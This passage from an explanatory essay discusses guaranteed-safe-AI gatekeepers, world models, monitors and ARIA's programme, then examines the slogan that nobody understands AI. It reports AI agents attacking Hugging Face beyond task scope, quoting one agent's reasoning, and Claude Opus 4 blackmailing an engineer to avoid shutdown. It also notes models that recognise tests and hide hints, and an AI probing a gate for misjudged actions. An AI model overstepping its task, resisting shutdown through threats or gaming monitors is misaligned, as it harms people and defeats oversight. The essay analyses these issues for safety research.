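The proof can't supply either of the needed lines. An engineer could derive the tank's world model from a more detailed theory of heat, but would then have to trust the theory and the measurements that went into it. In her 2026 open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann similarly warns that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system is still hard.

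Suppose a technician fits a stronger heater, which adds 0.8 degrees per kilowatt instead of 0.5. The proof is still valid and the gate still allows 4 kW at a reading of 76, but the tank can now reach 76.5 + 3.2 + 1 = 80.7 degrees.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicts and switches to a backup system if they disagree. After 4 kW at a reading of 76, the tank's model predicts a next reading between 75 and 80. On an ordinary day, with the tank at exactly 76 and d at 0, the stronger heater takes it to 79.2, which is within that range, so the monitor does not react. It may not raise the alarm until the tank is already too hot. A sensible operator would therefore set the limit well below the temperature that does damage.

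The paper also gives a formula for how such errors add up. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The old argument about self-rewriting AI uses the same formula for changes to the AI's goal. If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee for a year is only about 59%. A 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about one in 52 million. Establishing that by observation would require the factory to run for around 300 years (157 million minutes) without an error.

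It could get them in one year from 300 identical tanks. A tank, unlike a language model, can't recognise a test. But a capable AI behind the gate might look for actions that the world model describes wrongly, so a small ε for ordinary operation is much less reassuring.

A world model can be wrong in a very simple way. Some of the 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests happened because a test environment that was supposed to be isolated was connected to the internet. A world model of such a test would naturally include the line "nothing the AI does here can reach an outside computer". The testers could have proved from this line that the test was harmless, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof. They could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment.

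### Stronger and weaker versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 0 means that the part is missing, or for the verifier that it gives no quantitative guarantee. Some of the other levels are:

| Part | Level 1 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
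| Specification | A group of people judges whether the system is safe | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

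The tank's specification is at level 3, which covers limited properties that people can write out by hand. Its proof is short enough for level 10. A proof that a division program gives the right remainder needs no world model, because arithmetic is the same everywhere.

For strong guarantees, the paper requires a verifier at level 8 or above. It allows different levels within one system, so engineers could model sensors very strictly and nearby people more loosely. At the lower levels, the proof may again depend on an opaque neural network, either because the world model is a trained simulator or because the specification relies on a network to recognise harm. An AI that searches for actions the gate will allow may find ones that this network misjudges.

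### Dickson's argument

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this approach won't give strong guarantees against the main AI threats in the near future. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.
2. The AI threats that matter most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough.
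3. Even with a good model, people would lack the detailed measurements to put into it.
4. AI won't help enough with modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late.
5. Nobody can easily confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

Dickson illustrates the first step with the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software did not have certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

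Nobody in this debate denies the first step. In a reply to Dickson, Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works at ARIA, a British research-funding agency, objected that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Dickson had partly anticipated this. He thought rough estimates were a much more reasonable aim, but much less interesting than a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen.

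Both sides cite structural engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson points out that structural engineers call their results estimates, not guarantees. The history of bridges is good evidence for using explicit models but weaker evidence for proofs, because engineers also leave wide margins for error.

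### Bodies, minds and societies

The second step is the most important. Dickson's example is checking whether a piece of DNA could harm people. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a disease may take years to develop. Zac Hatfield-Dodds was equally doubtful in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

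One reader of Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because the 2024 paper suggests machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. That is far easier to prove, because it doesn't require simulating a body. A machine could compare every order with a list of known sequences and refuse any match of 50 letters or more, and programmers could prove that it never misses such a match. But the proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen, or a customer who orders pieces of 49 letters and joins them at home.

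The paper also includes the harder proposal. In one of its examples, an AI shows that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit, using a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease. Nobody has such a model, as Dickson says, but the reader is right that a useful machine could do without one.

Ammann replies to Dickson that a model can be good enough without being complete. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers couldn't easily model the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat some human opponents. As she acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the error in that approximation. The robot therefore shows that rough models can support good performance, but not that they can support a guarantee.

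Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for every one. This keeps the model true, but a wide enough set makes it useless. If the tank's model allowed for a worker who might pour in something that adds 20 degrees, no heater setting would pass at a reading of 76, and emergency cooling couldn't guarantee the limit either. Similarly, no chatbot advice is provably safe if the person who reads it might do anything. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. To be useful, the overapproximation would have to exclude most conceivable behaviour but include everything people will actually do.

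Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious reply. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to know much less than a defender, who has to rule out every weakness rather than find one. An AI could also change its plan as it went along, whereas a proof has to cover every permitted action in advance. And the AI's knowledge of the world might exist only in its weights, where nobody could audit it.

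The evidence since 2024 on the fourth step is mixed. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, and it has done so on a very large scale. He doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications, and the many faulty specifications in the CLEVER exercises suggest that these are still the hard part.

### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, engineers would still have to specify which outcomes are acceptable. They can usually do this for a tank or an aircraft, but for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they would need a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite philosophical proposals for one, but acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases.

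Engineers often replace a goal with a substitute that is easier to measure. A hospital might require its AI to keep the number of complaints low. In normal times, fewer complaints probably mean better care, but an AI that searches hard for ways to reduce them may make the complaints form difficult to find. The paper calls this a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

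The specification could instead forbid the AI to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful. This avoids having to predict the advice's effects, but it requires reading the AI's beliefs from its weights. The approach removes the need to interpret the network only if the specification concerns what happens outside it.

The paper replies that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. That is true, and training a network on a faulty reward creates a similar problem. But people may trust a system more if it comes with a proof, so a mistake in its specification could do more damage.

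### Proofs about hardware

A proof about a program usually assumes that the machine running it works. Attackers have exploited this assumption. For example, they can sometimes change bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly reading the row next to it, even if the software has no bugs.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro responded to this problem in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification. They would then combine these parts into larger systems and prove each system correct from the proofs of its parts. The hardware could enforce rules on any AI that ran on it. A chip might work only in one country, stop after a fixed time or shut down on a remote command. It would detect any tampering and erase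 its secret keys.

A chip could be designed to run for 30 days and then need a new permit, signed with a secret key. Its designers could prove that it never runs without a valid permit, if nobody can copy the key or set back the clock. However persuasive an opaque network on the chip was, it couldn't make the chip run without a permit, although it might persuade the person who signs permits to issue one. The proof would also cover only the kinds of tampering the designers had listed, and an attacker may think of another.

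The final step of Dickson's argument applies here. A buyer can check the proof, but she may not be able to tell whether it describes the chip on her desk. The factory might have made a mistake or added a backdoor, and she might have to take the chip apart to find out. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which sets out ARIA's own plans, lists this as an open problem and says that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to think it describes the system in question.

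### The cost in usefulness

A gate makes an AI safer by blocking proposals that nobody can prove safe, including good ones. If the world model is vague, the gate will block many good proposals. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that it couldn't replace generally capable AI, partly because it would be uncompetitive.

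Shorter guarantees take less work to prove. A company could verify that an AI is safe for the next hour, then shut it down or switch to a backup if no new proof is ready in time. Ammann describes a design in which the gate only has to prove that a simpler, trusted controller could still take over and make the system safe again, not that a plan is safe forever. The tank works this way, since the gate checks one minute ahead and relies on emergency cooling after that.

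This suits machines that have a safe state to return to. A car can pull over, though it can't just switch off on a motorway. A backup is much harder to specify for an AI that has already given a patient bad advice or published a false story. The 2024 paper's examples include a medical adviser and an AI that stabilises the climate, but its simplest proposals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, are far more convincing.

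### What each plan has to trust

The classical plan and guaranteed safe AI both rely on a sound proof checker. Their other assumptions are quite different:

| | Classical plan | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | How the program chooses actions and rewrites itself | What the permitted actions can cause, according to the world model |
| What people must understand | The AI's program | The gate, the specification and the world model |
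| What people must define | A benevolent goal | Unacceptable effects |
| What the hardware must do | Run the AI's program correctly | Run the gate correctly, measure the surroundings and leave the AI no other way to act |

Löb's theorem doesn't get in the way of the newer plan, because the gate stays the same however often the AI rewrites itself.

"Hotter than 80 °C" is also much easier to define than "benevolent". But this advantage shrinks as the AI's job gets broader. At the top level of the paper's scale, the specification covers everything people might want in every context and is at least as hard to write as the goal of a Friendly AI.

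The plans also differ in what happens when people are wrong about the world. In Yudkowsky's Copernicus example, the AI could correct its programmers' astronomy. Guaranteed safe AI requires people to understand the AI's surroundings, though not the AI itself. A gate with the programmers' astronomy in its world model would keep using it to approve actions until the monitor detected a discrepancy or somebody corrected the model.

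### The Safeguarded AI programme

Since mid-2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, launched the programme and was its first director. He wanted to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", by showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under this constraint in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

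ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the specialised AI that the gatekeeper needed, but it cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

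In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications to concentrate on cybersecurity. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer way to offer it, but progress had been too fast. Ammann, who had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society harder to attack, rather than to change how companies release AI.

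ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. An independent team will attack what they build. An American military programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 is a good precedent. It produced verified flight-control software, some of it for a helicopter with people on board. According to Ammann's letter, expert attackers couldn't break the software. This success showed that the software resisted hackers, but it didn't prove that the helicopter couldn't crash.

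Results from physical applications are modest so far. ARIA features one project, on the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses, and is now working with companies to test those uses. ARIA has not yet reported that a gatekeeper has controlled a real supply chain or power grid.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress rather than a failure to build world models, so they don't confirm Dickson's argument. But they do move the programme towards problems where his objections are weakest, because engineers can describe a computer far more exactly than a hospital or an economy. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

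## "Nobody understands how these models work" as a public argument

Few people outside research have heard of gatekeepers or world models. Most people know about opaque AI through the claim that nobody understands how it works, not even the people who make it. Campaigners, company directors, journalists and politicians all repeat this claim, but they want quite different things done about it.

### Who says it, and what they want

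In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed, warned of a race to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It called on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly.

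Two years later, Dario Amodei used the same premise to ask for something much milder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed because "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He borrowed Chris Olah's description of AI systems as "grown more than they are built". A gardener can choose the species and put up a trellis but can't determine the plant's exact shape. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). Anyone can plant a tomato seed and water it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

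Amodei wanted more interpretability research, a law making companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China that might provide some extra time. He didn't want governments to mandate inspections of models' internals yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI is grown rather than crafted. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence.

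American officials have mostly drawn milder conclusions. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the military research agency, so that the armed forces could use AI more. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, also asked for faster research, fearing that policymakers would otherwise have to choose between deploying powerful opaque systems and falling behind.

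Others wanted more oversight. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, liked the plan's cuts to red tape but found it unsettling that designers don't understand their own systems, and suggested that the federal government might need to do more about it. A group of US senators, quoted in the blog Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, raised a narrower legal concern that companies with black boxes may be breaking laws that require a clear understanding of how an automated system operates.

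In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N. to act*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Global News connected the bill with fears about rogue AI agents (2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). A person can want a ban because of what AI has already done, without having a view on whether experts can explain it.

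Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much time there is. In April 2025 Amodei would have bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, the tools might come three to nine years after such AI. He hoped that export controls would provide a lead of one or two years. Anthropic had the more modest goal of detecting most problems by 2027. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and called for new techniques (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain: AI creators race to understand their creations*, 2026).

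Yudkowsky and Soares are much gloomier. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to their book, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be, but they still want somebody to spend a billion dollars on it. People can support both a ban and research, and the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause, regulators and interpretable systems together.

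### Four claims in one sentence

"Nobody understands how these models work" can mean at least four things:

| Claim | True today? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can look inside a model. | False | Anyone with the weights can record every activation, though people who only use a chatbot can't. |
| Nobody can explain a given answer. | Partly true | Researchers can trace the main steps behind some short answers, but they can't fully explain a long one. |
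| Nobody can predict what a model will do in a new situation. | Partly true | Developers can predict a lot about ordinary requests, but they have failed to foresee serious misconduct. |
| Nobody can rule out a catastrophe. | True of very capable AI with wide access to the world | Tests, audits and proofs don't yet cover such a system. They can cover some narrow ones. |

People easily move from saying that no one fully understands AI to saying that no one can look inside it. Henry describes a university event in November 2026 at which the physicist Barak Shoshany, in a talk about existential risk, asked the audience who fully understands modern AI. The answer on the slide was that no one does, and that AIs are black boxes. Henry gave a short talk the same day arguing that AI is *not* a black box. He agreed that no one fully understands it, and objected only to the suggestion that no one can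 look inside.

The 2023 letter went further than Shoshany by saying that no one *can* understand these systems. That might mean that no one ever will, which nobody has shown.

Transluce, an independent research lab, provided a good example of an explained answer. In late 2024, language models commonly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Transluce's researchers recorded which parts of a small Llama model were most active when it made this mistake. Some of them usually responded to dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses, and in dates and verse numbers 11 does come after 9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work because he had never before seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. He also points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a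 five-line Python program.

People can also ask a model for its reasons. The New York Times, in *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem*, gives the example of a therapy model that recommends antidepressants and, when asked why, mentions mood swings and a family history of depression. People usually judge each other's decisions this way, but the article argues that it isn't good enough for most medical uses. One reason for caution is that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In a study that Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, models that had used a hint to reach an answer often didn't mention it.

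Explaining behaviour afterwards is also different from predicting it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be solving a benchmark. In reasoning that investigators read later, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This explains the behaviour quite clearly, but it only became available after the attack. Axios also reports that there was too much evidence for people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

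### From ignorance to unacceptable risk

People who use the slogan rarely spell out the whole argument. For those who want to stop the development of highly capable AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody understands a highly capable AI well enough to explain or predict much of what it does.
2. Without that understanding, nobody can be sure that it will behave safely in new situations.
3. If it behaves unsafely, it could cause a catastrophe.
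4. Nobody should build a system that could cause a catastrophe without good assurance that it won't.
5. So nobody should build a highly capable AI until people understand it.

The premise that nobody understands these models well enough is reasonable if "well enough" refers to what a safety team needs to know. Knowing a lot about individual neurons doesn't refute it.

People can be sure of what a model produces, or of limits on its effects, without understanding the model. Mathematicians are sure of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding Claude, and a gate can keep a chemical tank below 80 °C whatever the network behind it outputs. Understanding a model also doesn't always provide assurance. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which a model's answers often failed to reflect hazards that researchers could detect in its internal representations. The gap between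 detection and answers was 53 percentage points.

The step is much more convincing for an AI that gives advice, writes software and acts on the internet, because a proof would need an exact specification of good behaviour, which doesn't exist, and the model may recognise when it is being tested. So the premise should say that no other method *currently* gives enough assurance about such a system. That is probably true, but it depends on the state of several research fields and could become false even if networks stay opaque.

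Whether an AI's unsafe behaviour could be catastrophic depends on what the AI can do, and very little on how opaque it is. A completely opaque spam filter can do no worse than lose some email. Axios reports that the big AI companies know their models could carry out potentially catastrophic cyberattacks, and that they signed a letter calling for collective action. The evidence that AI could kill everyone is much less direct.

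Not understanding how a model works is no reason to think it will probably cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument for the claim in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a network trained towards one target will very probably end up pursuing another. Soares raised the same worry in 2018, when he compared training to evolution. A reader who rejects their argument may still accept that nobody can rule out a disaster.

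How much assurance is enough depends on values. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, or who thinks a rival country will build it anyway, might accept less. Amodei writes of AI progress that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." If he is right, a single company that stopped would give up its influence without removing the danger. His argument would be much weaker if governments could agree to stop together.

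He also writes that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such powerful systems work. But people aren't totally ignorant now, so it is unclear how much ignorance he would accept.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify. If the problem is a lack of assurance, any good source of assurance would solve it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (September 2025) is worded more carefully. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably", but it doesn't require anyone to explain a network.

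### "We know how LLMs work"

Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, thinks the slogan makes an ordinary technology seem mysterious. "We know how LLMs work," Salvaggio (2025) writes in *The Black Box Myth*. Large language models (LLMs) associate words in a vast mathematical space, but how training produces particular associations remains unclear.

Salvaggio's main example is a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was going to shut it down and was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. Axios (2025) said twice in *Behind the Curtain: The scariest AI reality* that Anthropic didn't know why. Salvaggio replies that the reason is fairly obvious, since the model was continuing a melodrama that the prompt had begun. The prompt left it two options, blackmail or accepting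 the shutdown, and 84% of the responses described blackmail.

This is a useful explanation, and Axios should have included it. But it attributes the result to the prompt without explaining how the model got from the prompt to the threat. The model might have treated the emails as fiction, or taken them as real and tried to stay in operation. These possibilities predict different behaviour at a real company, and only the first is reassuring. Knowing that language models associate words isn't enough to determine which one happened.

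Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general objection with an analogy to a car's differential, the set of gears that lets one wheel turn faster than the other in a corner. Quantum physics applies to every atom in it, but someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about the gears. The rules of gradient descent likewise apply to every weight in a network without explaining what the weights do together. They contrast neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant.

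Salvaggio also claims that what appears most often in the training data appears most often in a model's text. This is out of date as a rule for predicting models. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't have been common in its training data, because no proof existed.

His argument is stronger when he separates interpretability from transparency. A company may not know how its network reaches an answer, but it knows what data it collected, what instructions it gives the model before each conversation and how it filters the replies. A company that keeps these secret has chosen to do so, and it can't justify that choice by saying that nobody understands AI.

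### Medicines and surgeons

People already rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about exactly how they work. Salvaggio quotes a similar point from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that nobody understands a brain neuron by neuron, yet a person can follow rules and explain why she thinks something.

Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can provide valuable evidence, but they call it a fallacy to make an explanation of its internals the deciding condition for using it. A hospital lets a surgeon operate based on her exams, supervised practice and results, without needing a theory of her cognition. She can also be sued or lose her licence.

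They would authorise an AI for one use at a time, because its abilities can change sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, consultants with AI did better on many tasks. On one complicated management problem, however, they were 19 percentage points *less* likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. Each use would need six things:

- a defined area of use
- independent checks
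- monitoring after release
- someone who is responsible
- a way for people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

Each of the six counts as 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the lowest of these. A hospital tool with excellent test results but no way for patients to appeal would therefore score 0.

For a program that reads X-rays, evidence of reliability is a good answer to the slogan. A hospital can measure how often the program is right on a large sample of the patients it will see, and keep checking. But the institutions that make it reasonable to trust a program on this basis are often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 9.0% of the approval documents included a plan to study the device's performance after release.

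The comparison is weaker for a highly capable general AI. The drug sold in a pharmacy is chemically the same as the drug in the clinical trial, but an AI might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A careless surgeon can harm only her own patients, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same fault. A chatbot that will discuss anything has no defined area of use, so it would fail the first of the six requirements.

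The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose a medicine has a one in 10,000 chance of killing each patient. If a million people took it, about 100 would die, but doctors would probably notice and withdraw it well before then. Suppose instead that an AI has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The average number of deaths is about 800,000, but that average is misleading because the AI would kill either everyone or nobody. Its record would look perfect unless it killed everyone, and then nobody would be left to withdraw it. Regulators learned to manage opaque medicines by letting some patients come to harm first, which they couldn't do here.

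Licences that govern who may use a model, and for what, may also come too late, because they don't protect anyone from a model that its developer is still testing. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, as did the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

### Does the slogan frighten people unduly?

Salvaggio believes that talk of black boxes makes AI seem almost sublime, which helps companies sell it and spreads fear of doom. In his view, this draws attention away from people AI already affects. His account of the companies' motives is plausible, but he offers no survey or experiment showing how the slogan affects public opinion.

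Signature counts are weak evidence of whether this argument persuades people. The 2023 letter has about 32,000 signatures and the 2025 statement, which doesn't mention understanding, has about 134,000, but AI changed a great deal in the two and a half years between them. A better test would show some people a news story with the sentence "not even its makers understand it", show others the same story without that sentence, and ask both groups what they think governments should do.

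Officials' responses are some evidence that the slogan doesn't always cause panic. The Trump administration accepted the premise and decided to fund research so that it could use more AI. Axios complained in 2025 that neither the government nor the public seemed likely to demand better understanding.

Some versions of the slogan are misleading. Nita Farahany wrote in her newsletter that Anthropic had mapped only 1% of Claude's features, and concluded that 99% of the decision-making is "unknowable" in the AI that rejects a job application or sets an insurance rate. Unlabelled features may still be readable, however, and a study of Claude reveals little about an insurer's program, which may be secret rather than unreadable, as COMPAS is.

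Estimates of the percentage people understand are unreliable. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Amodei has said that people understand "maybe" 3% of how neural networks work. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Those figures also give about 3% at most, but they measure the share of concepts found rather than how much people understand, and the total number of concepts is a guess.

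It is easy to confuse not understanding a technology's consequences with not understanding how it works. Nobody fully understood the consequences of the railway, for example, but engineers could explain every part of a steam engine. Altman wrote in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI's growing abilities, and Axios quoted this in an article about companies that don't understand their own models.

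### The claim that the problem was solved

The most brazen misstatement was the opposite claim, that the black-box problem had been solved. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Biden about AI policy, and it repeated part of the letter in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. It wrote that advocates of safety rules often mention black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

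The Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry needed a reliable answer on whether anyone understands how these models work. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, noted a worry that people are building machines that will "far outstrip our comprehension and, ultimately, control". Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, used its *Written evidence on Large Language Models* to defend open-source AI and warn that "overbearing regulations" could hand leadership to China. If everyone could see how a model reasoned, there would be less reason to restrict its release, but some reason would remain because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to behave differently.

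Yudkowsky and Soares have collected responses to the statement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it wasn't a reasonable misinterpretation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true.

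The economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, also signed the letter to Biden. Carmack later said he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the statement "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue".

The firm didn't say which advances it meant. One well-publicised result from that autumn was Anthropic's use of a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a single-layer transformer, which falls far short of explaining GPT-4. In *EIS XIII*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper (2024) complained that Anthropic presented each new paper as groundbreaking, and suspected that this had contributed to the claim in the policy memo. Commenters on his post replied that Anthropic had always said the problem was far from solved, and that the investors were at fault. One called the claim a bald-faced lie. Casper accepted most of this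 but still thought that headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misunderstanding.

He is right about headlines, but a firm that gives evidence to a parliament is responsible for reading more than the headlines. Newspapers have sometimes been more careful. Van Rooyen (2026), in the November article *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, reported a claim that the black box is easier to open than people had feared, but also that South African experts considered the findings unverified. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by Andreessen Horowitz or its co-signatories to correct what they told the American and British governments.
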